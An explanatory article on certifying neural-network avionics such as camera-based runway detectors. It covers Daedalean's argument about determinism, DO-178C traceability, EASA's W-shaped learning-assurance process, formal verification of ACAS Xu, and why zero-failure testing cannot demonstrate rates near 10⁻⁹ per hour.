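# Certifying learned aircraft systems by testing them against real operating conditions

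## The claim and what aircraft certification requires

Machine learning produces software by using a training procedure to set a program's parameters from examples, so no programmer has to write out the rules. Avionics companies want it mainly for visual tasks, such as finding a runway in a camera image, spotting other aircraft, and picking a safe place to land. Most such programs are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable parameters, called weights, often number in the millions. Before an aircraft with such a system can enter commercial service, an aviation authority has to certify it by judging, from the manufacturer's evidence, that it is safe enough. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The methods that both accept were developed for software that people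 write line by line, and they are poorly suited to neural networks. A common complaint is that a neural network is non-deterministic, so nobody can know in advance what it will do.

Luuk van Dijk, founder and at the time chief executive of the Swiss company Daedalean, answered that complaint at an industry webinar in November 2020. Aviation Today quoted him as calling the worry about non-determinism "a bit of a red herring", on the grounds that engineers can reproduce and analyse everything the network does. On this view, the developer's real job is to show that the data from the lab are "sufficiently representative of the randomness" outside. Van Dijk had a product to certify, as Daedalean was developing camera-based avionics with the manufacturer Avidyne. He still said that regulators should not step aside and that the public should not be satisfied until developers have proved their systems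 safe.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The network in the aircraft is a *frozen model*: training ended in the lab, and the weights no longer change. The same image, with the same internal state, always gives the same output, which is what *deterministic* means.
2. Engineers can therefore analyse it. They can rerun any case, look inside the network and make predictions about its behaviour that a test could refute.
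3. The uncertainty that remains lies in the environment, in what the camera will happen to see.
4. So the applicant, meaning the company that seeks certification, has to show that the training and test data represent that environment.

Developers choose whether to freeze a network's weights. Some networks keep adjusting their weights in use, but van Dijk had already ruled those out for aircraft in an interview with Head (2019), *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*, because he would have "no idea how to prove anything about it". Reproducibility also requires running the frozen model on suitable hardware, according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. Conventional avionics mostly keeps uncertainty about the environment away from the computer. Van Dijk describes the industry as outlawing uncertainty and passing it to the human pilot. A camera system that takes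 over the pilot's task of looking outside must also deal with that uncertainty.

Even in van Dijk's own account, representative data were not quite enough. He told Head that the developer must also prove that the network can flag an *out-of-distribution input*, a scene completely unlike anything in its training, instead of reporting a landing strip at random. Requiring this safeguard means admitting that any data set will lack some of what the aircraft encounters.

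### Training and testing a runway detector

A runway detector, for example, might consist of a camera in the nose of an aeroplane and a neural network that receives each image and returns the position of the runway's corners, or reports that there is no runway. In principle every image x has a correct answer f(x), but nobody can write down the function f. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) defines *supervised learning* as collecting pairs of x and f(x), usually with small measurement or labelling errors, and using them to find a model that approximates f. For the runway detector, people mark the corners by hand in many thousands of images. The training procedure runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the human's marks, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many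 times.

Daedalean trains its network until it is about as reliable as the people who annotated the images, according to Avionics News (2023). The company then freezes that version, releases it to partners such as aircraft makers, and uses their comments in the next version. It repeats this several times a year. Because each version is a separate model, a test result for one does not automatically hold for the next.

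Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the weights and the *validation set* to compare candidates, such as a network with twenty layers and one with fifty. They use the *test set* only after choosing a single model, to estimate how it will do on images that weren't used to develop it. If they used the test set to choose the model, the estimate would tend to be too optimistic. Suppose fifty candidate networks all miss the runway in 2% of images in the long run, with independent errors, and the developer tries all of them on the same 1,000 test images. The lowest error rate among the fifty will probably be close to 1%, so a developer who picks that network and reports its score will make the error rate look half as large as it is. Cima and colleagues allow developers to test several models on the test set only under careful control, and they correct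 a passage in an earlier report that was unclear about this.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, such as paved runways, daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and a normal approach angle. The *operational distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in real service, and the *test distribution* is how often each kind occurs in the test data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training or test distribution and the operational distribution. *Representativeness* is how closely the proportions in a data set match those in service. *Coverage*, which EASA calls completeness, is how much of the ODD appears in the data set at all.

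A data set can be complete without being representative, and vice versa. If one image in 10,000 shows a wet runway against a low sun, the set covers that condition, but it does not represent an airport where pilots face it on one approach in 20. A set that matches the proportions seen in service may contain no example of something that happens once in a million landings. Van Dijk spoke only of representativeness. In an outline of the industry's draft standard that Collins Aerospace (2023) presented, the data should be both complete and representative relative to the ODD.

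The proportions matter even when the software is deterministic. Suppose the detector misses 1% of runways in clear conditions and 20% against a low sun. If 1% of the test images have a low sun, the measured miss rate is 1.2%. If 10% of approaches in service have a low sun, the same detector, with identical weights, misses 2.9% of runways.

### Failure conditions and permitted rates

Certification of a large aeroplane starts from what could go wrong, regardless of the technology involved. A *failure condition* is a condition affecting the aeroplane or people that is caused by one or more failures or errors, such as an autopilot steering towards a runway that is not there. The manufacturer identifies these conditions, grades each by severity, and must show that the more severe ones are correspondingly rarer. The table gives the severity scale from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024),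 which is guidance, not law. It also lists the *design assurance level* (DAL) for software that could cause each condition. The DAL grades how rigorously the developer must work.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
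| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; significantly more work for the crew | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The runway detector could belong in several of these rows, depending on how its output is used. A misplaced frame might count as minor if the detector only draws it on a display for a pilot who can see the runway. The same mistake could kill everyone on board if an autopilot follows the frame to touchdown with nobody watching.

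*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reconstructs the simple origin of the figure of one in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the whole fleet, each must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A second derivation starts from the accident record of an older generation of aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of those due to systems. Dividing that rate of system-related accidents by the same hundred conditions also gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure has stayed the same even though fleets have since grown into the thousands.

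The FAA defines the rate as the expected number of times the condition will occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their total flying hours. This makes it an average over the operational distribution, which covers every airport, season and time of day in which the fleet will fly. A miss rate from testing can therefore stand in for the certification figure only if the tests include conditions in the same proportions as in service, or if the analyst corrects for the difference. Van Dijk's demand for representative data is thus consistent with the existing rules.

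With narrow exceptions, the rules also require that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition. No data set can satisfy this requirement, because it applies however improbable the failure is. The FAA adds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because the calculations are uncertain.

It is unclear whether a missed runway counts as a "failure" in this sense. The FAA distinguishes failures, in which a part no longer functions as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. When a network misses a runway against a low sun, the processor still works and the weights are the ones the developer installed. The fault arose during development, so it is closer to an error. For errors, the authorities rely more on the quality of the development process than on rates of occurrence.

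### Development assurance and DO-178C

Engineers know from experience how often a pump or a relay breaks, and they can combine such rates into a failure rate for a whole system. There is no agreed way to calculate a rate for design mistakes, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by the verification company Rapita Systems. Engineers also can't test every case, because a complex system has too many states. The FAA therefore lets the applicant use *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences would be worse. The choice of assurance level depends on the severity of the failure condition and, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on possible mitigations in the system's architecture, such as an independent backup.

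The usual guidance for software is DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA published in December 2011. By then, its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. DO-178C sets objectives whose number depends on the software level. Rapita Systems lists 71 for level A, 69 for level B and 62 for level C.

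A hand-written program makes the main objectives easy to follow. Suppose it sounds a horn when the aeroplane is low and the landing gear is not down, unless the pilot has silenced the horn. The developer writes this behaviour as a requirement and refines it until a programmer can code from it. *Traceability* means that every requirement leads to the lines of code that implement it, and that every line leads back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it should not be in the aircraft. The developer then derives tests from the requirements and measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests exercise and is unrelated to coverage of the operational design domain. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in the decision (here the height, the gear and the silenced horn) can change the outcome by itself. Rushby points out that, besides making testing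 thorough, this forces the requirements to be as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement reaches.

None of this yields a failure rate per hour. Van Dijk said at the same webinar that nothing in the process guarantees that the system will fail no more than once in 10⁷ hours. (Aviation Today printed "107 hours", evidently because the exponent lost its formatting.) The point is correct and predates the dispute about neural networks. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the permitted failure rates fall by a factor of a hundred from one severity class to the next, while the developer only collects more evidence that the code is correct.

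The best answer that Rushby offers, from earlier work by the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood and others, runs through the probability that a program is *perfect*, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates. Perfect software never fails, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

More evidence of correctness lowers the first factor and therefore the product, which helps conventional software considerably. It does very little for a runway detector that has missed 1% of its test images, because those misses already show that the network is imperfect. The first factor is then 1, so the product equals the second factor, the failure rate in service. This difference limits Van Dijk's comparison with ordinary avionics. Neither kind of software comes with a guaranteed failure rate, but only hand-written software could plausibly have a rate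 of zero.

In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been officially attributed to software error. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software acted on false sensor readings, came later.) He credits this record partly to the guidance and partly to experienced companies, thorough accident investigation and slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next. Little of that carries over to a new technology.

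### Why learned weights break the trace from requirement to code

Engineers cannot trace any individual weight in the runway detector to a requirement in its specification. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, unlike in traditional aerospace software, engineers neither code the parameters by hand nor derive them from physics.

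Machine learning makes it hard to write a complete requirement, even before any code exists. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey written at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, gives the example of a runway. Nobody can define, in words or even in a formal model, every way a runway may look in every kind of weather and light and through every sensor's quirks. Developers use millions of images instead, "betting", in the survey's word, that the data will complete the requirement. They then can't trace the program back to a written requirement, so they lose the usual way of showing that it does everything it should and nothing else. Mislabelled or unbalanced data can leave unintended behaviour in the network, and ordinary software development activities would neither prevent nor measure it.

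Structural coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. The code that runs the network is largely loops of multiplication and addition with few decisions in them, so a single test image may exercise nearly every line. A developer could report full coverage after that one image and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle others.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the objectives at level D, where only a limited subset applies, and concludes that a learned component can meet them despite the mismatch. Vidot and colleagues expect no change to the regulations themselves, provided that training ends before installation, but the standards that applicants use to show compliance fall short. Van Dijk had similarly told Head that existing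 safety processes should work mostly unmodified, and that the new method would concern the requirements for the subsystem that contains the network.

If images replace detailed requirements, they deserve careful scrutiny. According to Rushby, most errors in airborne software come from incorrect requirements rather than incorrect code. An unrepresentative data set is like an incorrect requirement, because the network may fit it closely and still be unsafe.

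### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean proposed a replacement for the lost trace in a joint report of March 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA called it a first major step towards defining *learning assurance*, the agency's name for planned activities that give confidence in a learned component and its data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests at each level. The proposal adds a second V for data and training, and the result looks like a W. Cima and colleagues, in the follow-up report, describe the steps, here with the runway detector filled in:

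1. *Requirements management.* The developer derives from the needs of the whole system what the detector must do, for example how far from the runway it must find it, and in what conditions.
2. *Data management.* Staff collect and label images according to those requirements and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. *Learning process management.* Before training begins, the developer settles the error measures, the candidate designs, the rule for choosing among them and the computing environment.
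4. *Model training.* Training and validation alternate until one best model remains.
5. *Learning process verification.* That single model faces the test set. The developer studies its failures, estimates its performance on new images, and hands both to the safety assessment.
6. *Model implementation.* Engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines in the lab.
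7. *Inference model verification and integration.* They check that the converted model still performs as it did, and that it meets its limits on time and memory.
8. *Independent data and learning verification.* A separate check establishes that the developer used the data correctly throughout, and that the data are complete and representative with respect to the requirements.
9. *Requirements verification.* The finished system goes back against the requirements it started from.

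The first and last steps are ordinary system development. Between them, requirements lead to data and then to a model, rather than to code. The data management step and the independent check on the data both include what van Dijk demands, so EASA had in effect accepted it as one of several parts of certification months before the webinar. The proposal is also partly Daedalean's work, and van Dijk co-wrote the follow-up report. EASA's name on it shows that the regulator found the approach worth developing, which is some way short of approving a product.

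The W sets the order of the work, but not how closely the images must match real operations or how many are needed to support a rate of 10⁻⁷. Even the starting point remains difficult. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds only limited guidance in the agency's framework on how to get from assumptions about the aircraft's operation to an operational design domain for the network. For the runway detector, this means deciding, among other things, how low the sun can be before the system is outside its domain. Without that limit, no one can tell whether the images cover the domain.

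## What reproducibility and analysis of the trained model establish

Van Dijk's first two premises, that a frozen model is deterministic and that engineers can analyse it, are disputed in the industry. EUROCAE, the European avionics standards body, says on its AI working group's web page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describing a research project on safety-critical AI, also sees a conflict between the "stochastic nature" of neural networks and the need for deterministic software. Engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace disagree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable", and Durand and colleagues state that the models they consider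 always give the same output for the same input.

The two sides are partly using "non-determinism" to mean different things. The word refers to at least four phenomena, and freezing the weights removes only one of them.

### Four things called non-determinism

Training is random by design. The developer starts from random weights and shuffles the images, using a pseudo-random number generator whose starting value is called the *seed*. Different seeds lead to different weights. Freezing removes this randomness for any single installed model, because the trained weights become a fixed file and every aircraft can carry the same one. The FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI depends on whether the model is frozen.

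Arithmetic can also vary between runs. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Warden gives an example in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*. If a program adds 0.00000005 to itself and then adds 1, it prints 1.00000012. If it starts from 1, it rounds each small number away and prints 1. A parallel processor splits long sums among its cores and combines the partial results in the order they arrive, which changes from run to run. Over the trillions of operations in a training run, such differences are almost certain to occur, even with the same seed. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. In a guide that Warden cites, it lengthened a training run from 28 minutes to 105.

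Even with frozen weights, a detector running on parallel hardware in flight could return runway corners that differ in the last digits for the same image, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order each time. This would rarely matter unless a value lay very close to a threshold, such as the confidence above which the detector reports a runway. Engineers avoid the problem by choosing a processor and code that always add in the same order. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance also ties the approval to the hardware and software that the applicant validated, and any change to them requires an analysis of what the applicant must show again.

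Timing also varies, because data may or may not be in the processor's fast memory and other tasks may interrupt. An aeroplane on approach at 70 metres per second moves seven metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that was correct when measured is wrong if it arrives late. Freezing the model doesn't prevent variation in timing either, but avionics engineers have long known how to handle it. They reserve processor time for the task, establish an upper limit on how long it can take, and discard any output that misses its deadline.

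Even a deterministic program can be sensitive to small input changes, so that a slight disturbance of the input changes the output a lot. Durand and colleagues count this among the major failure modes of learned models. A camera practically never takes exactly the same image twice, so a pilot might see the frame around the runway jump or vanish for no visible reason, and might reasonably call that random. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, but a developer has to demonstrate this. The usual remedies are to train and test on deliberately disturbed images and, for small networks, to prove that small disturbances have no effect.

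Van Dijk is therefore right about the installed model, provided that the hardware is suitable. EUROCAE's phrase applies to the training process, and perhaps to how a sensitive network appears to behave in the cockpit, but not to a frozen model on a well-chosen processor.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Whenever the developer trains a new version, randomness in training affects the result again. If the old and new detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 test images, their scores are identical whether they miss the same 20 images or 40 different ones between them.

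Google researchers Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020) measured how much the predictions of such twins can differ. In *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, they trained 40 identically configured networks on a public set of 45 million advertising records to predict which advertisements people would click. The networks' predictions deviated from the average of all 40 by 36.3% of that average. When the networks started from identical weights, or saw the data in the same order, the figure was lower but still above 20%. Some of this spread reflects differences in accuracy among the 40 networks. In a much larger advertising system, with hundreds of billions of training examples, two networks still differed by 12 to 13%.

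More data does not solve the problem, because training can settle on any of many solutions that are about equally good on average but differ on individual cases (Snapp and Shamir, 2021, *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*). Snapp and Shamir found this effect even in networks with two hidden units, using artificial data.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with images instead of advertisement clicks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which shared most of their training and differed only in the random choices made in the last stage. They then tested all the copies on degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set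 of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Result | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Images on which two copies disagree, ordinary test set | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| The same, only the kinds of object that ObjectNet also contains | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Images on which two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 55.5% |
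| Standard deviation of that accuracy between copies | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

On the ordinary test images, accuracy varied between copies by a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. For ResNet-50, the choice of seed mattered more than 20 times as much on pixelated images, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on degraded ones. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet is to be expected, because ResNet-50 gets only 26% of those images right and two copies that are both wrong will seldom give the same wrong answer. But D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the spread in accuracy. It could on the ordinary images (p = 0.203), but on ObjectNet some copies were better than others (p = 0.002). D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many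 equally good models the training will return.

In one of their medical examples, ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage. Accuracy varied more from network to network on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. An avionics supplier that replaces the nose camera with a new model should expect similar variation.

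An updated runway detector therefore has to be retested on the whole test set, including images from difficult conditions, where versions differ most. If the test set matches real operations, equal scores imply roughly equal failure rates, which supports van Dijk's position. But what pilots have learned about when the old version fails may not apply to the new one.

Developers can reduce the differences. Shamir and colleagues replaced the kinked function in each network unit with a smooth one, and the figure fell from 36.3% to 22.5%, with slightly better accuracy. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) recommends averaging the outputs of several networks. Snapp and Shamir found that starting from a previous model's weights also helps, but Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, warn that this may tie the new model to a bad solution.

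Durand and colleagues advise developers to record the seeds, starting weights, hardware and software versions so that they can repeat a training run, but argue that the finished model and its test set are sufficient for certification. This position is consistent, because if the authority approves one particular file, it does not matter that the same training process could have produced others.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

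Let F be the set of inputs for which the frozen model gives an unacceptable output. An "input" here includes any internal state, such as a memory of earlier images. Because the model is deterministic, F is fixed once the weights are. An input in F leads to a failure every time, and an input outside F never does. If X is the input that happens to arrive in service, then

P(failure) = P(X is in F),

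where the probability comes from the operational distribution. The model contributes the set and the environment contributes all of the chance.

Suppose the detector fails whenever a wet runway reflects a sun between three and five degrees above the horizon, and only then. An engineer who replays a recorded approach a thousand times will see the detector fail every time or never. If one approach in 50,000 meets those conditions, the failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. With one approach every two flight hours, that is 10⁻⁵ per hour, just within the limit for a major failure condition.

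Because the model is deterministic, an engineer can reproduce a reported failure, study it, and check whether a repair works. But determinism doesn't reveal which inputs belong to F or how often they occur. It also means that running the same model on a second computer doesn't protect against this kind of failure, since both computers will fail on the same image.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way, although it had no machine learning on board. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its maiden flight, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket measured its attitude and movement with two units that had identical hardware and software. Most of the software came from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the unit before launch. The routine kept running for a while after lift-off, although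 Ariane 5 had no use for it then. About 37 seconds into the flight, it tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias from floating-point form into an integer format that was too small for it. This caused an error, and the processor shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit also shut down because it had the same software and measured the same motion.

Investigators reproduced these events in simulation. The Ariane 4 software had contained the same faulty conversion, but no Ariane 4 flight triggered it, whereas Ariane 5 triggered it on its first flight. The set F was the same, but its probability had risen from practically zero to practically one.

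The developers had analysed the danger and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The simulated flights on the ground used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with the expected trajectory would have exposed the fault. Van Dijk's fourth step requires such testing for neural networks, and it is sound advice for ordinary software as well.

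The two cases differ in how the failure can be repaired. After the Ariane accident, investigators could identify a single operation and say how to protect it. When a neural network fails to detect a runway, thousands or millions of weights have contributed to the result, so there is no faulty line to correct. The developer instead retrains the network, which produces a new F that may not have the old failure but may have others.

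### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Replaying cases tests only inputs that someone has thought of or recorded. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. The standard test case for verifying neural networks in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict".

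The designers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified avionics. An experimental replacement used 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handled one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each had only five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 units in six hidden layers.

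Each of those units computes max(0, x), a function known as ReLU. It either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once it is settled which of the two every unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. The trouble is that 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* presents a method that avoids trying most of them:

1. The engineer states the opposite of the desired property, for example that an intruder is straight ahead and the network still reports "clear of conflict".
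2. The solver combines this statement with the equations of the network and looks for an input that satisfies both.
3. It splits the problem into two cases, unit on or unit off, only where it cannot make progress otherwise.
4. If it finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. If it runs out of possibilities, the property holds.

On 42 of the networks, the solver proved two properties, both that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead. It proved another property, about distant and slow intruders, on 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the remaining four. A fourth property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. In one network, the solver found an input for which the advice contradicted the original table, and the plan was to fix this by retraining.

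The solver also proved that, for one chosen input, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's input values would alter the advice, and found that a change of up to 0.05 could. Specialists who looked at similar cases for *DeepSafe* (2017) considered them borderline and unimportant. *Reluplex* notes that the solver used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

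Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, because the aircraft turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes, and a different network may be in use a second later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) included the motion of the aircraft and verified two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the 45 networks themselves prevent every collision.

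Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply one. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded all positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Then they started from every possible near-collision, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any of them could have begun at a safe distance.

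Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find a situation in which the system with rounded inputs could let the aircraft come too close. The aircraft still came too close when they replayed the situation with the original networks and without the rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran proved the system safe at drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound, but only for the version with rounded inputs. They suggest that designers could build the rounding into the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table and be easier to verify.

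These networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show how a finished product would perform. It does illustrate how much the value of verification depends on which property engineers choose to prove. Five years of work had made these networks a popular benchmark for verification, yet a direct search still found near-collisions within a minute.

Bak and Tran also compared their backward search with random testing. An earlier evaluation had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran 100 batches of that size. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In the same-altitude runs, random testing found no failure with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

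The backward search can find very rare members of F, but it doesn't show how often they will occur in service. Random tests estimate how often failures occur, but only for the distribution from which the tester draws the cases. Bak and Tran drew them evenly from the whole operating range, and real traffic is not spread evenly over that range.

A proof is also valid for only one set of weights, so a developer who relies on proofs would have to repeat them for every update. Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that how much robustness a verifier can prove varies greatly between models trained with different seeds.

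### Why a camera network is harder to verify

ACAS Xu has two features that a runway detector lacks. An engineer can describe "an intruder straight ahead and closing" by giving ranges for five numbers. The network's advice could also be checked against the original table, which contained the recommended advice for a dense grid of situations. For the one network that *DeepSafe* examined, the table provided 2,662,704 labelled inputs.

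A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and no list of ranges for those numbers separates the images that show a runway from those that don't. The important property is that the detector finds the corners in every image of a runway within the operational design domain, but an engineer cannot state this formally, for the reason Vidot and colleagues gave.

An engineer can specify the images close to one particular photograph by allowing each pixel to change a little. A proof then covers that photograph with some noise added. According to Durand and colleagues, this can represent realistic sensor errors, but it leaves out changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale. Some methods do cover such changes, but they interfere with the training or need a complete model of how the image forms. In 2023 Durand and colleagues also found formal verifiers too slow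 for real aerospace networks and limited to small, simple designs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to specify what a runway looks like. For now, developers learn about the F of a camera network mostly from examples, so premise two also depends on the data.

### The dispute over explainability

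"Analysable" could also mean that people can understand why the network gave a certain output. Daedalean seems to have changed its emphasis here. In 2019 Head reported that the company was concentrating on convolutional networks that "do lend themselves to explanation". In September 2022, in Future Transport News' *Explainable AI*, the company asked whether explainable AI could provide a way to apply DO-178C to neural networks, and answered "We think not". It proposed instead to demonstrate that performance on the sample carries over to new data (*generalisation*), and to measure the "domain gaps" between the two.

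Daedalean has a good case on DO-178C. A typical explanation of an image network is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output, which does not provide the trace from requirement to code that the guidance requires. If someone could translate an entire network into readable requirements, a programmer could implement those directly, without the network. Durand and colleagues go further and argue that the certification argument does not need explanations and should rest on the performance of the whole system. They accept that explanations may help with debugging and after an accident.

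EASA asks for explainability mostly for other reasons. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's definition: the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. Engineers and auditors need this information to find the causes of wrong behaviour and justify the design. Pilots and air traffic controllers need it to decide whether to act on what the system tells them, especially as the first applications are meant to assist a human. EASA also wants systems to record data that accident investigators can use, and it expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully understand the network.

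Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network, from Daedalean's work with EASA, that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had shown the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. A count of errors would have recorded one false alarm. An explanation identifies the shape that misled the network, which helps developers look for other objects that might do the same and for images missing from the training set. It does not show how often the aircraft will encounter traffic cones. The disagreement between Daedalean and EASA is therefore narrower than it sounds, since Daedalean rejects explanations as a route to compliance with DO-178C, while EASA wants them for finding faults and informing crews.

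## Statistical theory: how much testing a failure rate requires

Even if an applicant does everything van Dijk asks for and draws its test approaches from exactly the distribution of approaches the fleet will fly, it still needs enough of them to support the failure rate in the safety assessment. For the severe failure conditions, that number is far beyond any test programme.

### The zero-failure rule

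The best result a test can have is no failures. If the runway detector fails with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes such a clean run unlikely. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every p that would have given a clean run a probability below 5%. The largest p that survives satisfies

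(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so p ≈ 3/n. Three thousand approaches without a failure therefore support a failure probability below about one in 1,000. For a system that runs continuously, T failure-free hours support a failure rate below about 3/T per hour. The last column of the table uses the fleet from Rushby's calculation, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

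| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

Only the first row is remotely practical, and an applicant has no fleet in service before certification.

These figures also assume that the test produces no failures. With one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. In practice the developer would probably retrain the network after a failure, and strictly speaking the count would then restart from zero for the new weights.

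A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly the limit the applicant wants to show, it has a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a failure rate almost 60 times lower than that limit.

### Why nobody can test down to 10⁻⁹

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, and researchers worked out its consequences decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would provide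 little information about the failure rate.

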